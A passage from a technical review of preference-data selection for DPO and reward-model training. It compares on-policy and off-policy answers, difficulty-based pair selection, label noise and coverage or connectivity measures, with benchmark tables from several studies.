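Developers can also move the policy toward the data by fine-tuning it on the chosen answers before DPO. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) did this with pairs collected for a different family of models. Plain DPO converged slowly on them, and the extra stage made the updates more stable. However, this stage trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers, which makes the policy worse when those answers are worse than its own.

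### The coverage-improvement theory

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why fresh answers from the model being trained should help. In its version of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt, an annotator labels them, DPO produces a new policy, and the cycle repeats.

"Coverage" has a narrow meaning here. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of numerical features of an answer, and let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance of those features among the answers that policy $\pi$ writes. The coverage coefficient of a target policy $\pi^*$ is the smallest $C$ for which

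$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi)$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds in every direction of the feature space. A smaller $C$ means better coverage. If formality has a variance of 1 in the target's answers but only 0.02 in the current policy's, $C$ is at least 50, because the labels rarely compare a formal answer with an informal one.

Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after round $k$, $n$ the number of pairs per round, and $C(r)$ the worst coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. Leaving constants and logarithms in a factor $A$, the error after the next round is at most

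$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A \cdot C(r_k)}{n}$$

A better policy has better coverage, which makes the next batch of labels more informative. For example, we can set $A/n = 0.01$, the starting distance to 2, and $C(r) = e^{2r}$, an upper bound that always holds. If we treat the formula as exact, the distance falls to 0.74, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over four rounds. A learner that takes all four batches from the starting policy keeps the initial coefficient of 55 throughout and only reaches 0.37. It would need about 43 batches to reach 0.11.

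The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and come from the true preferences.
- Every policy is the starting model reweighted by a linear function of fixed features, and the target is one of these policies.
- The target's answers vary in every feature, and coverage worsens with distance in a regular way.
- Each batch is large enough for the poor coverage at the start, and the true rewards are bounded.

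Real language models change their features during training, and real annotators have biases. The lower bound for offline learning is also a worst case, built around a starting policy that is especially hard to learn from.

The theory doesn't favour answers just because the policy being trained wrote them. If another model wrote the data, that model's coverage replaces the starting policy's and may be better. Kim and colleagues' fastest method takes half of its data from a fixed distribution, computed in advance to vary in all the features, and converges in two rounds.

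In the chat experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained for three rounds on its own answers, labelled by a reward model. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 32.0 to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4 over the three rounds, while off-policy DPO reached 41.3 after three passes over its data. But the two models scored equally on MMLU, and the off-policy model did better on TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5).

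In a second test, on summaries, the off-policy version reused the first round's pairs for five passes and soon stopped improving, while the version with fresh answers kept improving. But the fresh version also saw five times as many different pairs. A fairer control would have drawn as many different pairs from the starting policy. *AERO* (2026) gives another reason for caution: online DPO raised the same Llama model's Arena-Hard score only from 18.0 to 18.2.

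### Four combinations of authors

Yan and colleagues compared the policy's own answers with outside ones, both as chosen and as rejected answers. To produce the on-policy answers, the 33B model wrote eight solutions to each MATH training problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst using the reference solution. This gave 5,826 pairs. The off-policy chosen answers were the reference solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from an early 7B Qwen model. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the trained policy full marks on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, a benchmark used only for testing.

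| Chosen / rejected | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Baichuan 33B / Baichuan 33B | 7.9% | 52.8% | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Reference / Baichuan 33B | 4.8% | 47.9% | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| Baichuan 33B / Qwen | 4.3% | 41.2% | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Reference / Qwen | 3.2% | 39.5% | 28.6% | 80.2% |

The paper concludes that any off-policy data weakens DPO. Only the 33B columns test this directly. In them, the fully off-policy pairs tied on one benchmark and trailed by 1.3 points on the other, which is within sampling error for 2,000 problems. The 13B columns seem to support the conclusion strongly, but they show a small model learning from a much better one. The first combination is also the only one in which a single model wrote both answers, so similarity between the answers may explain part of its lead.

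The 33B model's clearest losses were on SuperCLUE, after training on the mixed pairs. In these pairs, one answer is much more probable under the policy than the other, whereas the reference and Qwen answers are about equally improbable. That gap in probability may explain the losses. This explanation also fits Cai and colleagues' finding that pairing a policy's own failed programs with GPT-4o's correct ones gave worse results than training without rejected answers.

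*CroCo* (2026) kept the pipeline fixed and changed only which model wrote the answers. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained with DPO on its own answers. It gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, when it trained on answers from aya-3B. Those answers had improved aya-3B in 11 of 14 settings under the same pipeline. *CroCo* attributes the gap to authorship rather than quality, but answers that are good enough to improve a 3B model may still be too weak for a 9B one.

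### Training a reward model on a policy's attempts

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for programming from on-policy data. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on 24,000 problems, rewarding programs that passed all tests, and saved the eight programs it wrote per problem. They discarded programs from the first 100 of 250 training steps and paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. The programs ranged widely in quality because the policy was improving during training. They also added programs written for the wrong problem as further rejected answers, then trained an existing Skywork reward model on the whole set.

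They used the result to train fresh copies of two policies, with these average scores on four coding benchmarks:

| Source of reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Original Skywork reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, another code reward model | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Running the tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler even outperformed the tests that had supplied its labels, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its finer-grained scores. Part of its lead over Skywork came from rejecting code that does not parse. Adding the same check to the original Skywork model raised the 8B policy's average to 32.0, leaving a gap of 6.6 points attributable to the new training data.

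None of the comparisons isolates the effect of on-policy answers, because the new data was also specific to code and had labels from verified tests. One comparison does show the effect of the labels. Zhu and colleagues collected a second set of programs from the same 8B model on problems with machine-written tests. A policy trained with the resulting reward model scored 11.6 on CodeForces, compared with 16.0 for the original set, so on-policy answers don't make up for poor labels.

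CodeScaler also worked well for models whose answers were not in its training data. Its advantage over test-based training was larger for the 14B policy than for the 8B one, and it beat Skywork at picking the best of eight programs by Llama-3.1-8B (21.8% correct against 19.7%). It stayed useful as training continued. When Zhu and colleagues extended the 8B run to 650 steps, the reward and the share of correct programs kept rising together. Reward models for chat may transfer less well, because working programs have much in common whoever writes them.

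### Gains from other models' answers

Geng and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence against a general need for on-policy data. They trained a Tülu policy only on answers from two small Qwen models, and its score rose from 12.2 to 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 31.2 to 42.6 on MATH.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a drop in accuracy that could easily be blamed on off-policy data but had a different cause. Instella's developers ran DPO on the Olmo team's pairs of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B answers, and accuracy fell below that of the starting policy. The same recipe had not harmed a dense model. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network. The mechanisms that balance the load between those parts did not suit DPO's low learning rate. When the developers switched these mechanisms off, training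 on the same off-policy pairs improved the answers and preserved reasoning.

Developers of open models have not settled on one recipe. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, ran separate DPO ablations for their two model sizes. They trained the released 8B model on online pairs, which use newly generated answers, and the 70B model on both offline and online pairs.

### When on-policy data helps

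Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, argue that the answer depends on how far the policy has come. They trained several models for two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's answers or the policy's own at the start of the round. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores:

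| First round, second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama always gained more from training on its own answers, while Phi-2 always did better with the dataset's answers. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, needed training on the dataset's answers first and then on its own.

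Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A policy that rarely writes good answers can't discover them by sampling from itself, so it first needs varied examples from outside. Once it writes good answers regularly, it gains more from high-quality ones, usually its own. To tell which stage a policy is in, they use PairRM to compare its answers with the dataset's. If the policy wins more than half of the comparisons, it should train on its own answers. At the start, Llama won 62%, Phi-2 23%, and Zephyr 40%. Zephyr's win rate rose to 66% after a round of training on the dataset.

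With Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B added, the rule picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers, when it won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from the dataset (8.5 points against 5.5). However, nine of the 14 successes came from the three weakest models, whose scores are all below 10%, where many of the differences are too small to mean much.

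One experiment suggests that the rule is more than advice to use whichever answers are better. Sun and colleagues gave Zephyr answers written by Llama, which were better than the dataset's but less varied. Llama's answers added 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 12.7 for the dataset's, and 8.6 in the second, compared with 3.0. The dataset's answers may have helped more in the first round because they were more varied. They may also have had larger differences in quality within each pair, since two samples from one model probably differ less than two answers from UltraFeedback's many models.

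Kim and colleagues' results fit the stage account, because their policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept improving with training on its own answers. Their summary test, however, compared the policy's fresh answers with ones it had written before training. Kim and colleagues called the older answers "off-policy", but Sun and colleagues, who compared a policy's answers with other models', would count them as on-policy in a first round.

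Other results fit this account less well. Geng's policy improved when trained on chosen answers that were neither varied nor better than its own, although the account predicts only which data helps more, not whether weak data helps at all. The Apertus team kept offline pairs for its larger model, though one might expect the policy's own answers to suffice there. The account also treats each pair as wholly on-policy or wholly off-policy, so it doesn't explain why mixed pairs hurt Baichuan or why a small share of on-policy answers helped in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

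Still, Sun and colleagues' test is one of the few measures here that a developer can compute before training, and it needs only a sample of the policy's answers and a preference model. The result applies to one combination of policy, dataset and labeller, and can change after a single round of training.

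## The view that difficulty must match the model

A pair can have a correct label, a good chosen answer and a clear gap, and still depend on a distinction that a small model can't learn. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Gao team that measured label noise) argue that such pairs do harm and that developers should drop those that are too hard for the model they are training. This claim about single pairs is similar to Sun and colleagues' earlier argument that the best source of answers depends on how far the policy has progressed.

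### Two measures of difficulty

The learned step is the training step after which a policy ranks a held-out pair correctly and keeps doing so. If $m_t$ is the pair's implicit margin after $t$ steps of DPO, then

$$\text{LS} = \min\{\,t_0 : m_t > 0.4 \text{ for all } t > t_0\,\}$$

A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a modelled preference of 60% for the chosen answer, so it is not enough for that answer to score just above the other one. The policy never trains on the pair itself, so the result does not depend on when the pair would have appeared in training.

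Gao and colleagues computed learned steps for 300 UltraFeedback pairs, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten training subsets per model. The steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order in all 40 runs.

Finding the learned step means testing every pair after every update, which is too expensive for a whole dataset. The cheaper measure is validation loss. A developer splits the dataset in half, trains a model with DPO on one half, and computes the DPO loss of each pair in the other half:

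$$\text{VL} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

In each of the four models, the average validation loss and the average learned step had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93.

Validation loss is a decreasing function of the implicit margin, so picking the easiest pairs is nearly the same as picking those with the largest implicit margins, which Deng and colleagues tried with mixed results. They treat a large implicit margin as a sign that the label is right, while Gao and colleagues treat it as a sign that the pair is within the model's capacity. The margin alone isn't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

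A pair's explicit margin is different from its difficulty. Hard pairs tended to have longer answers and lower margins, whether GPT-4 or the reward model ArmoRM scored them. But the easy and hard groups overlapped so much that neither length nor margin could be used to identify a hard pair.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

The selection method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train one model on each with ordinary DPO. Do this three times, which gives six models.
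2. Score each pair with the three models that did not train on it, and average the three losses.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest losses (half of them, for UltraFeedback) and train the policy on these with DPO, from easiest to hardest.

The table compares the resulting policies with ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo judged the first three measures.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, selective | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, selective |
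|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The gain of "9–16%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points of raw win rate. With the length correction, it falls to 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. They also took the DPO win rates from the paper that introduced SimPO, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. They chose to keep half of the data after testing policies on the AlpacaEval prompts, which probably inflates the result a little.

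Performance on GSM8K dropped partly because the selection removes many mathematics questions, which are often among the hard pairs. Mistral's score also fell because the policy gave correct answers in a chatty style that the benchmark's marking program did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6.

In a second set of experiments, the team did its own DPO runs on four policies with two datasets, UltraFeedback and a cleaner mix of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla. Policies trained on the pairs in order from easy to hard improved at first, then got worse when they reached the hard pairs. Policies trained on only the easy pairs, in random order, did about as well as the sorted runs had done before reaching the hard pairs, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order. The team used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the winners in these comparisons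 and in the tests of rival explanations and model size below. Wins judged by a reward model are weaker evidence than wins judged by people or even by GPT-4, because the policy may only have learned a style that the reward model scores highly.

### Whether the hardest pairs are mislabelled

A pair with a wrong label would also have a high validation loss. To test whether label noise explained the decline, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the Argilla data and trained Mistral-7B again. The decline remained, and they concluded that label noise was not its main cause.

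The flipping experiment makes it unlikely that most hard pairs are mislabelled, but a third of them could be. Flipping every label in the hardest group can only help if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% are wrong, flipping corrects those but makes the other 70% wrong, so the policy learns from more errors than before. Even if every wrong label in the dataset were in the hardest 40%, more than 20% of all labels would have to be wrong for flipping to help.

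A more targeted test flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM disagreed with. This raised the length-corrected win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. However, flipping labels this way corrects only the errors that ArmoRM detects, and it adds new ones where ArmoRM disagrees with a correct label.

The team's own examples from the Argilla data suggest a mixture of causes:

- In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answer is written in a childish voice full of giggles and bounces, which any model can learn to avoid.
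- Three pairs near the point where performance starts to fall have correct labels but need real skill, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino.
- The hardest pairs include clear label errors. One prompt asks for punctuation to be added to a title. The rejected answer does just that, while the chosen one goes on to describe the scenery of the Pacific coast.

The other explanations tested were about training. If the policy was forgetting the easy pairs as it moved on to hard ones, mixing random pairs into every batch should have helped, but it didn't. Raising or lowering the learning rate did not prevent or delay the decline either.

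*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, gives better evidence that wrong labels don't fully explain why hard pairs give worse results. The researchers treated the scores of an oracle reward model as the truth and compared easy with hard pairs for training reward models, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Easy pairs gave better results in all three, especially with small base models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. Easy pairs still did better when the researchers added noise to the scores. But they define an easy pair as one with a large gap in reward, so the result supports wide margins at least as much as it supports matching difficulty to the model.

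### Difficulty and model size

If hard pairs exceed a model's capacity, a larger model should be able to handle more of them. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data, sorted from easy to hard, with ten runs per size. They fitted a parabola to the win rates and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. That share was 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. On a dataset of 7,000 pairs, the 14B model could use about 1,200 more pairs than the 3B model before its win rate began to fall.

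This is the most direct evidence that difficulty depends on both the data and the model, but it is thin because it comes from three model sizes in one family, one small dataset, and one judge, ArmoRM. Label errors could produce the same pattern. A larger model probably ranks pairs more accurately, so it would put the mislabelled ones in the last fifth of its ranking. A smaller model would mix them in with good pairs, so its performance would start to drop sooner.

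A difficulty ranking transfers between models better than a cut-off does. Pairs that were easy for a small Qwen model were mostly easy for a larger one too. A 7B model still benefited from training on pairs in the 3B model's order of difficulty, though slightly less than from using its own ranking. A publisher could therefore supply a rough ranking with a dataset, but no fixed cut-off would suit every developer's model.

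Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, go further and argue that a pair that helps one model may harm another. They estimate a pair's influence by checking whether training on it would move the model in the same direction as training on a separate validation set:

$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; d)$$

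Here $\ell(\theta; d)$ is the loss on pair $d$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the validation set. They sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Only the middle third improved the models steadily. The lowest third made them worse at ranking new pairs, and the highest third led to overfitting.

Computing influence took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1B model, so the study replaced it with two measures that are faster to compute. One is the implicit margin, and the other is how much a pair's loss falls when the model trains on the validation set. The study kept the pairs in the middle range of both, which for Llama-3.1-8B were 64% of the data. Training on these pairs gave a win rate of 87.1% against the starting policy on AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 78.4% for all pairs, 75.9% for a random 64%,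 and 61.2% for the dropped pairs. The selections for two models overlapped more when the models belonged to the same family.

Like Gao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues drop the hardest pairs, but they also drop the easiest. *RightDiff* similarly favours pairs of medium difficulty.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reran Selective DPO with GPT-4.1 as the judge and got mixed results. On Llama-3-8B, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 16.8% with ordinary DPO to 30.4%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. On Mistral-7B, the raw rate rose from 4.7% to 5.5% and the corrected rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. Arena-Hard scores hardly changed. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from longer answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method's corrected rate was only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. A score that low seems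 more likely to reflect a failed training run than an effect of difficulty.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, tested the idea on prompts instead of pairs. Each policy wrote its own answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst of five for DPO. The measure of a prompt's difficulty was the average reward of ten sampled answers, with a low average meaning a hard prompt. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback prompts or on equally many easier ones:

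| Policy | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts helped every policy, but less than easy ones did. The difference was smallest for the strongest policy, where it was almost zero, which fits the idea that capacity matters. Adding the hardest quarter of the prompts to the rest slightly lowered the scores of the two weaker policies. Tülu did best with the easiest 30% of prompts, scoring 38.9, compared with 34.4 with all prompts and 33.5 with a random 30%.

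A reward model's scores for different prompts may not be comparable, so a low average reward might reflect a prompt's topic rather than its difficulty. Still, when GPT-4o rated the difficulty of 800 prompts, more than 85% fell in the same quartile as when ranked by average reward.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard prompts useful for training. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard didn't help, and neither did replacing the chosen answers with better ones, taken from 20 samples or from a 70B model. These results count against the simplest explanation, that hard prompts fail because the policy rarely writes a good answer to them.

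### Evidence that hard pairs help

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, on the grounds that DPO gives these pairs the most weight. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on selections from four datasets, with these length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All pairs |
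|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

Reward models trained on the hardest 10% of the data scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on a random 10%, but models trained on the full dataset scored higher still in three of four cases.

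Qi and colleagues use "hard" in a different sense. They measured the margins with a Llama-3 model that had already been through preference training, not with the policy they then trained. This also undermines their argument about weight, since DPO starts by giving every pair the same weight, whatever its margin in another model. Their comparison with Selective DPO is not a fair test either, because they limited that method to 10% of the data, although Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs also hurts. They also describe the method as using a reward model's uncertainty, which the original does not.

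None of this explains why the hardest pairs beat random ones. The selection even starts with the pairs that have the most negative margins, which should include many label errors. *AIR* similarly finds in favour of prompts whose answers are close in quality.

Hard pairs may also be useful with another training method. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* defines a hard pair by a small gap in the judge's ratings. The paper trains Llama-3-8B with DPO on the other pairs, then trains it to imitate the chosen answers of the 7,387 hardest ones, so the policy does not have to separate two answers that are nearly alike. Compared with DPO on all pairs, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 20.4% to 16.6%. Moving more pairs to imitation reduced the AlpacaEval score to 6.5% with 18,653 pairs and 3.8% with 30,653.

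Researchers also measure the difficulty of instruction data relative to a model. *DavIR*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, scores each example by the relative drop in its loss when a given model is fine-tuned. Examples that the model already knows or can't learn score low. Training on 6% of the Alpaca instruction dataset, selected this way, gave better LLaMA and Gemma models than training on the full dataset.

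## The view that data must cover what the model will face

Supporters of coverage judge datasets against their intended use, because a dataset can leave out the questions users will ask even if all its pairs are correctly labelled, clearly separated and suitably difficult. They want a dataset's prompts and answers to resemble those the model will handle, and its comparisons to provide enough information to rank answers that nobody has compared.

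### Three tests of whole datasets

Shen and colleagues made the first attempt to compare whole preference datasets using simple measurements. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each of four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (answers compared for safety) and LMSYS (votes from a public website where users compare chatbots).

In the test of size described earlier, adding more pairs from the same dataset often failed to raise RewardBench scores. The choice of dataset mattered much more than the number of pairs. At every size, UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety. A reward model trained on 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs beat one trained on 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs, apparently on the safety pairs. HH-RLHF also includes comparisons for harmlessness, though, so its pairs are not all off topic, and noisier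 labels may explain part of the gap.

The number of pairs in a dataset is also a poor guide to how much a reward model can learn from it. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF reached 95% of their final accuracy on its own test pairs with only 10 to 25% of the training data, while those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half.

The second test flipped 30% of the labels at random. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. These percentages overstate how well the models did, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. The lowest figure is for Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, where a peak accuracy of 70% is plausible. With that peak, the model would be right only 55% of the time after the labels were flipped, and guessing would keep 71% of the peak.

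As in Wu's experiment, flipped labels mainly made the reward models less confident, moving their predictions toward 50% but usually not past it. On RewardBench, this improved calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For UltraFeedback, the average mismatch fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident. Confidence fell fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF had more wrong labels to begin with. No dataset overtook another on the RewardBench tasks as the noise increased, so which dataset was best depended more on the content of the pairs than on random noise.

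For the third test, they measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. They called a pair "high information" if the similarity was below 0.8, and compared training on such pairs with training on equally many random ones. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. The embeddings came from a model with at most 33 million parameters, which may miss distinctions that a larger reward model can detect. Alternatively, how much a model learns from a pair may depend on what it has already learned.

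### Comparisons as a graph

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* defines coverage exactly. We can draw the answers to a prompt as points and connect two points whenever the dataset includes a comparison between them. A reward model can rank two answers that nobody compared directly if a chain of comparisons links them, but errors add up along the chain. Without such a chain, the comparisons do not determine their order.

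The paper measures the strength of these links with a number called connectivity:

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\big(\Delta_f-\Delta_g\big)^2\Big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y}\big[f(x,y)-g(x,y)\big]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward models of the permitted type, and $\Delta_f$ is the difference between $f$'s scores for the two answers in a pair. The numerator measures how much the two models disagree on the training comparisons, and the denominator measures how much they disagree on the test answers, ignoring any constant added to all scores for a prompt. The infimum is the ratio for the two models that the training data separates worst, relative to their disagreement in testing. A connectivity of zero means that two models can agree on every training pair and still rank test answers differently.

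For one prompt with four answers, A to D, and a fixed number of comparisons, connectivity equals the number of answers times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian. The Laplacian is a matrix that records how often the dataset compares each pair of answers.

| Comparisons, spread evenly | Eigenvalue | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 0 | 0 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D (a chain) | 0.20 | 0.78 |
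| All six pairs | 0.67 | 2.67 |

Suppose the scores of two reward models differ by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the four answers. On each comparison in the chain, the models disagree by only 1. Dividing the average squared disagreement, 1, by the variance of the differences across the answers, 1.25, gives a ratio of 0.8, which is close to the minimum. The full set of six pairs includes A–D, on which the models disagree by 3. Comparing all six raises the average squared disagreement to 3.33 and the ratio to 2.67, so the same number of labels makes the error much easier to detect.

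Most public datasets compare only two answers per prompt, so their graphs are just separate pairs of points. The links between prompts come from the reward model, which applies what it learns about one prompt to others. For a reward model that multiplies fixed features by adjustable weights, connectivity is

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \lambda_{\min}\big(\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\big)$$

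where each $\Sigma$ records how the features differ between the two answers in a pair, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The formula finds the combination of features that varies least in the training pairs relative to the test pairs. If answers in the test pairs often differ in whether their code runs, and answers in the training pairs almost never do, connectivity is low. This measure is essentially the reciprocal of the coverage coefficient in Kim and colleagues' theory of on-policy training, so here a larger value is better.

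### How margin and connectivity combine

A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference. The paper uses this fact to prove a lower bound on accuracy that holds with high probability:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta^*|\geq k\big) - \frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\right]$$

$\Delta^*$ is the true score difference of a test pair, $D$ is a constant, and Comp grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with the number of training pairs. The first term is the share of test pairs whose margin is at least $k$. The second term bounds the share of pairs on which the model's error reaches $k$.

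Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, 70% have a margin of at least 2, and $D\cdot\text{Comp}/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is 0.3. Setting $k=1$ guarantees an accuracy of 0.9 − 0.3 = 60%, and $k=2$ guarantees 0.7 − 0.075 = 62.5%. If connectivity halves, the two guarantees fall to 30% and 55%. Wide margins make up for some of the lost connectivity because it takes a larger error to reverse a ranking.

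The margins in this bound are those of the test pairs, and the true preferences determine them. The bound is therefore not a reason to train on pairs with wide gaps. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward model can represent the true scores.

A simulation with 16 invented items tested the role of connectivity. Connectivity was 3.28 when the rejected answers came evenly from the whole range of quality. It fell to 0.03 when they came almost entirely from the bottom of the range, and to 0.006 when they came almost entirely from the top. Reward models trained on data from either extreme were inaccurate. A developer who always pairs each answer with the worst one available may therefore lose information about the middle of the range.

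But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. The formula is based on the two reward models that are hardest to separate, and the true one may not be among them. When the researchers chose rejected answers to raise connectivity, accuracy improved only when the true score differences were large. When the differences were small, no choice of comparisons helped much.

### Four public datasets

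The paper applies connectivity to real data in its comparison of four public datasets, described earlier. Each reward model was a single linear layer on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a stronger reward model had relabelled the UltraFeedback test pairs. SHP consists of answers by Reddit users.

| Training dataset | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
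| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Neither margin nor connectivity alone matches the datasets' order by accuracy. SHP has the smallest margin and the highest connectivity, but it ranks second in accuracy, behind UltraFeedback. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* explains this order by combining the two measures. SHP beats the two safety-related datasets because its comparisons better cover the general instructions in the test, and UltraFeedback beats SHP because it also has wide margins.

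This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for connectivity alone is weak. Connectivity has a rank correlation of 0.6 with accuracy across four datasets, and a random ordering of them would have a 5 in 24 chance of matching at least that well. The gap between HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF is also close to the measurement error.

The connectivity values are puzzling. Under the paper's general definition, training pairs drawn from the same source as the test pairs should have a connectivity of 1, because any two reward models disagree equally on both. But UltraFeedback scores only 0.0009 on its own test pairs, less than SHP. Estimating a smallest eigenvalue in thousands of dimensions from 10,000 pairs is difficult, which may have distorted the figures.

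A different test set could also reverse the order. PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity to UltraFeedback's general instructions, yet it was the best of Shen's four datasets on safety. A publisher can't report a single connectivity score for all users, because each intended use needs its own test pairs.

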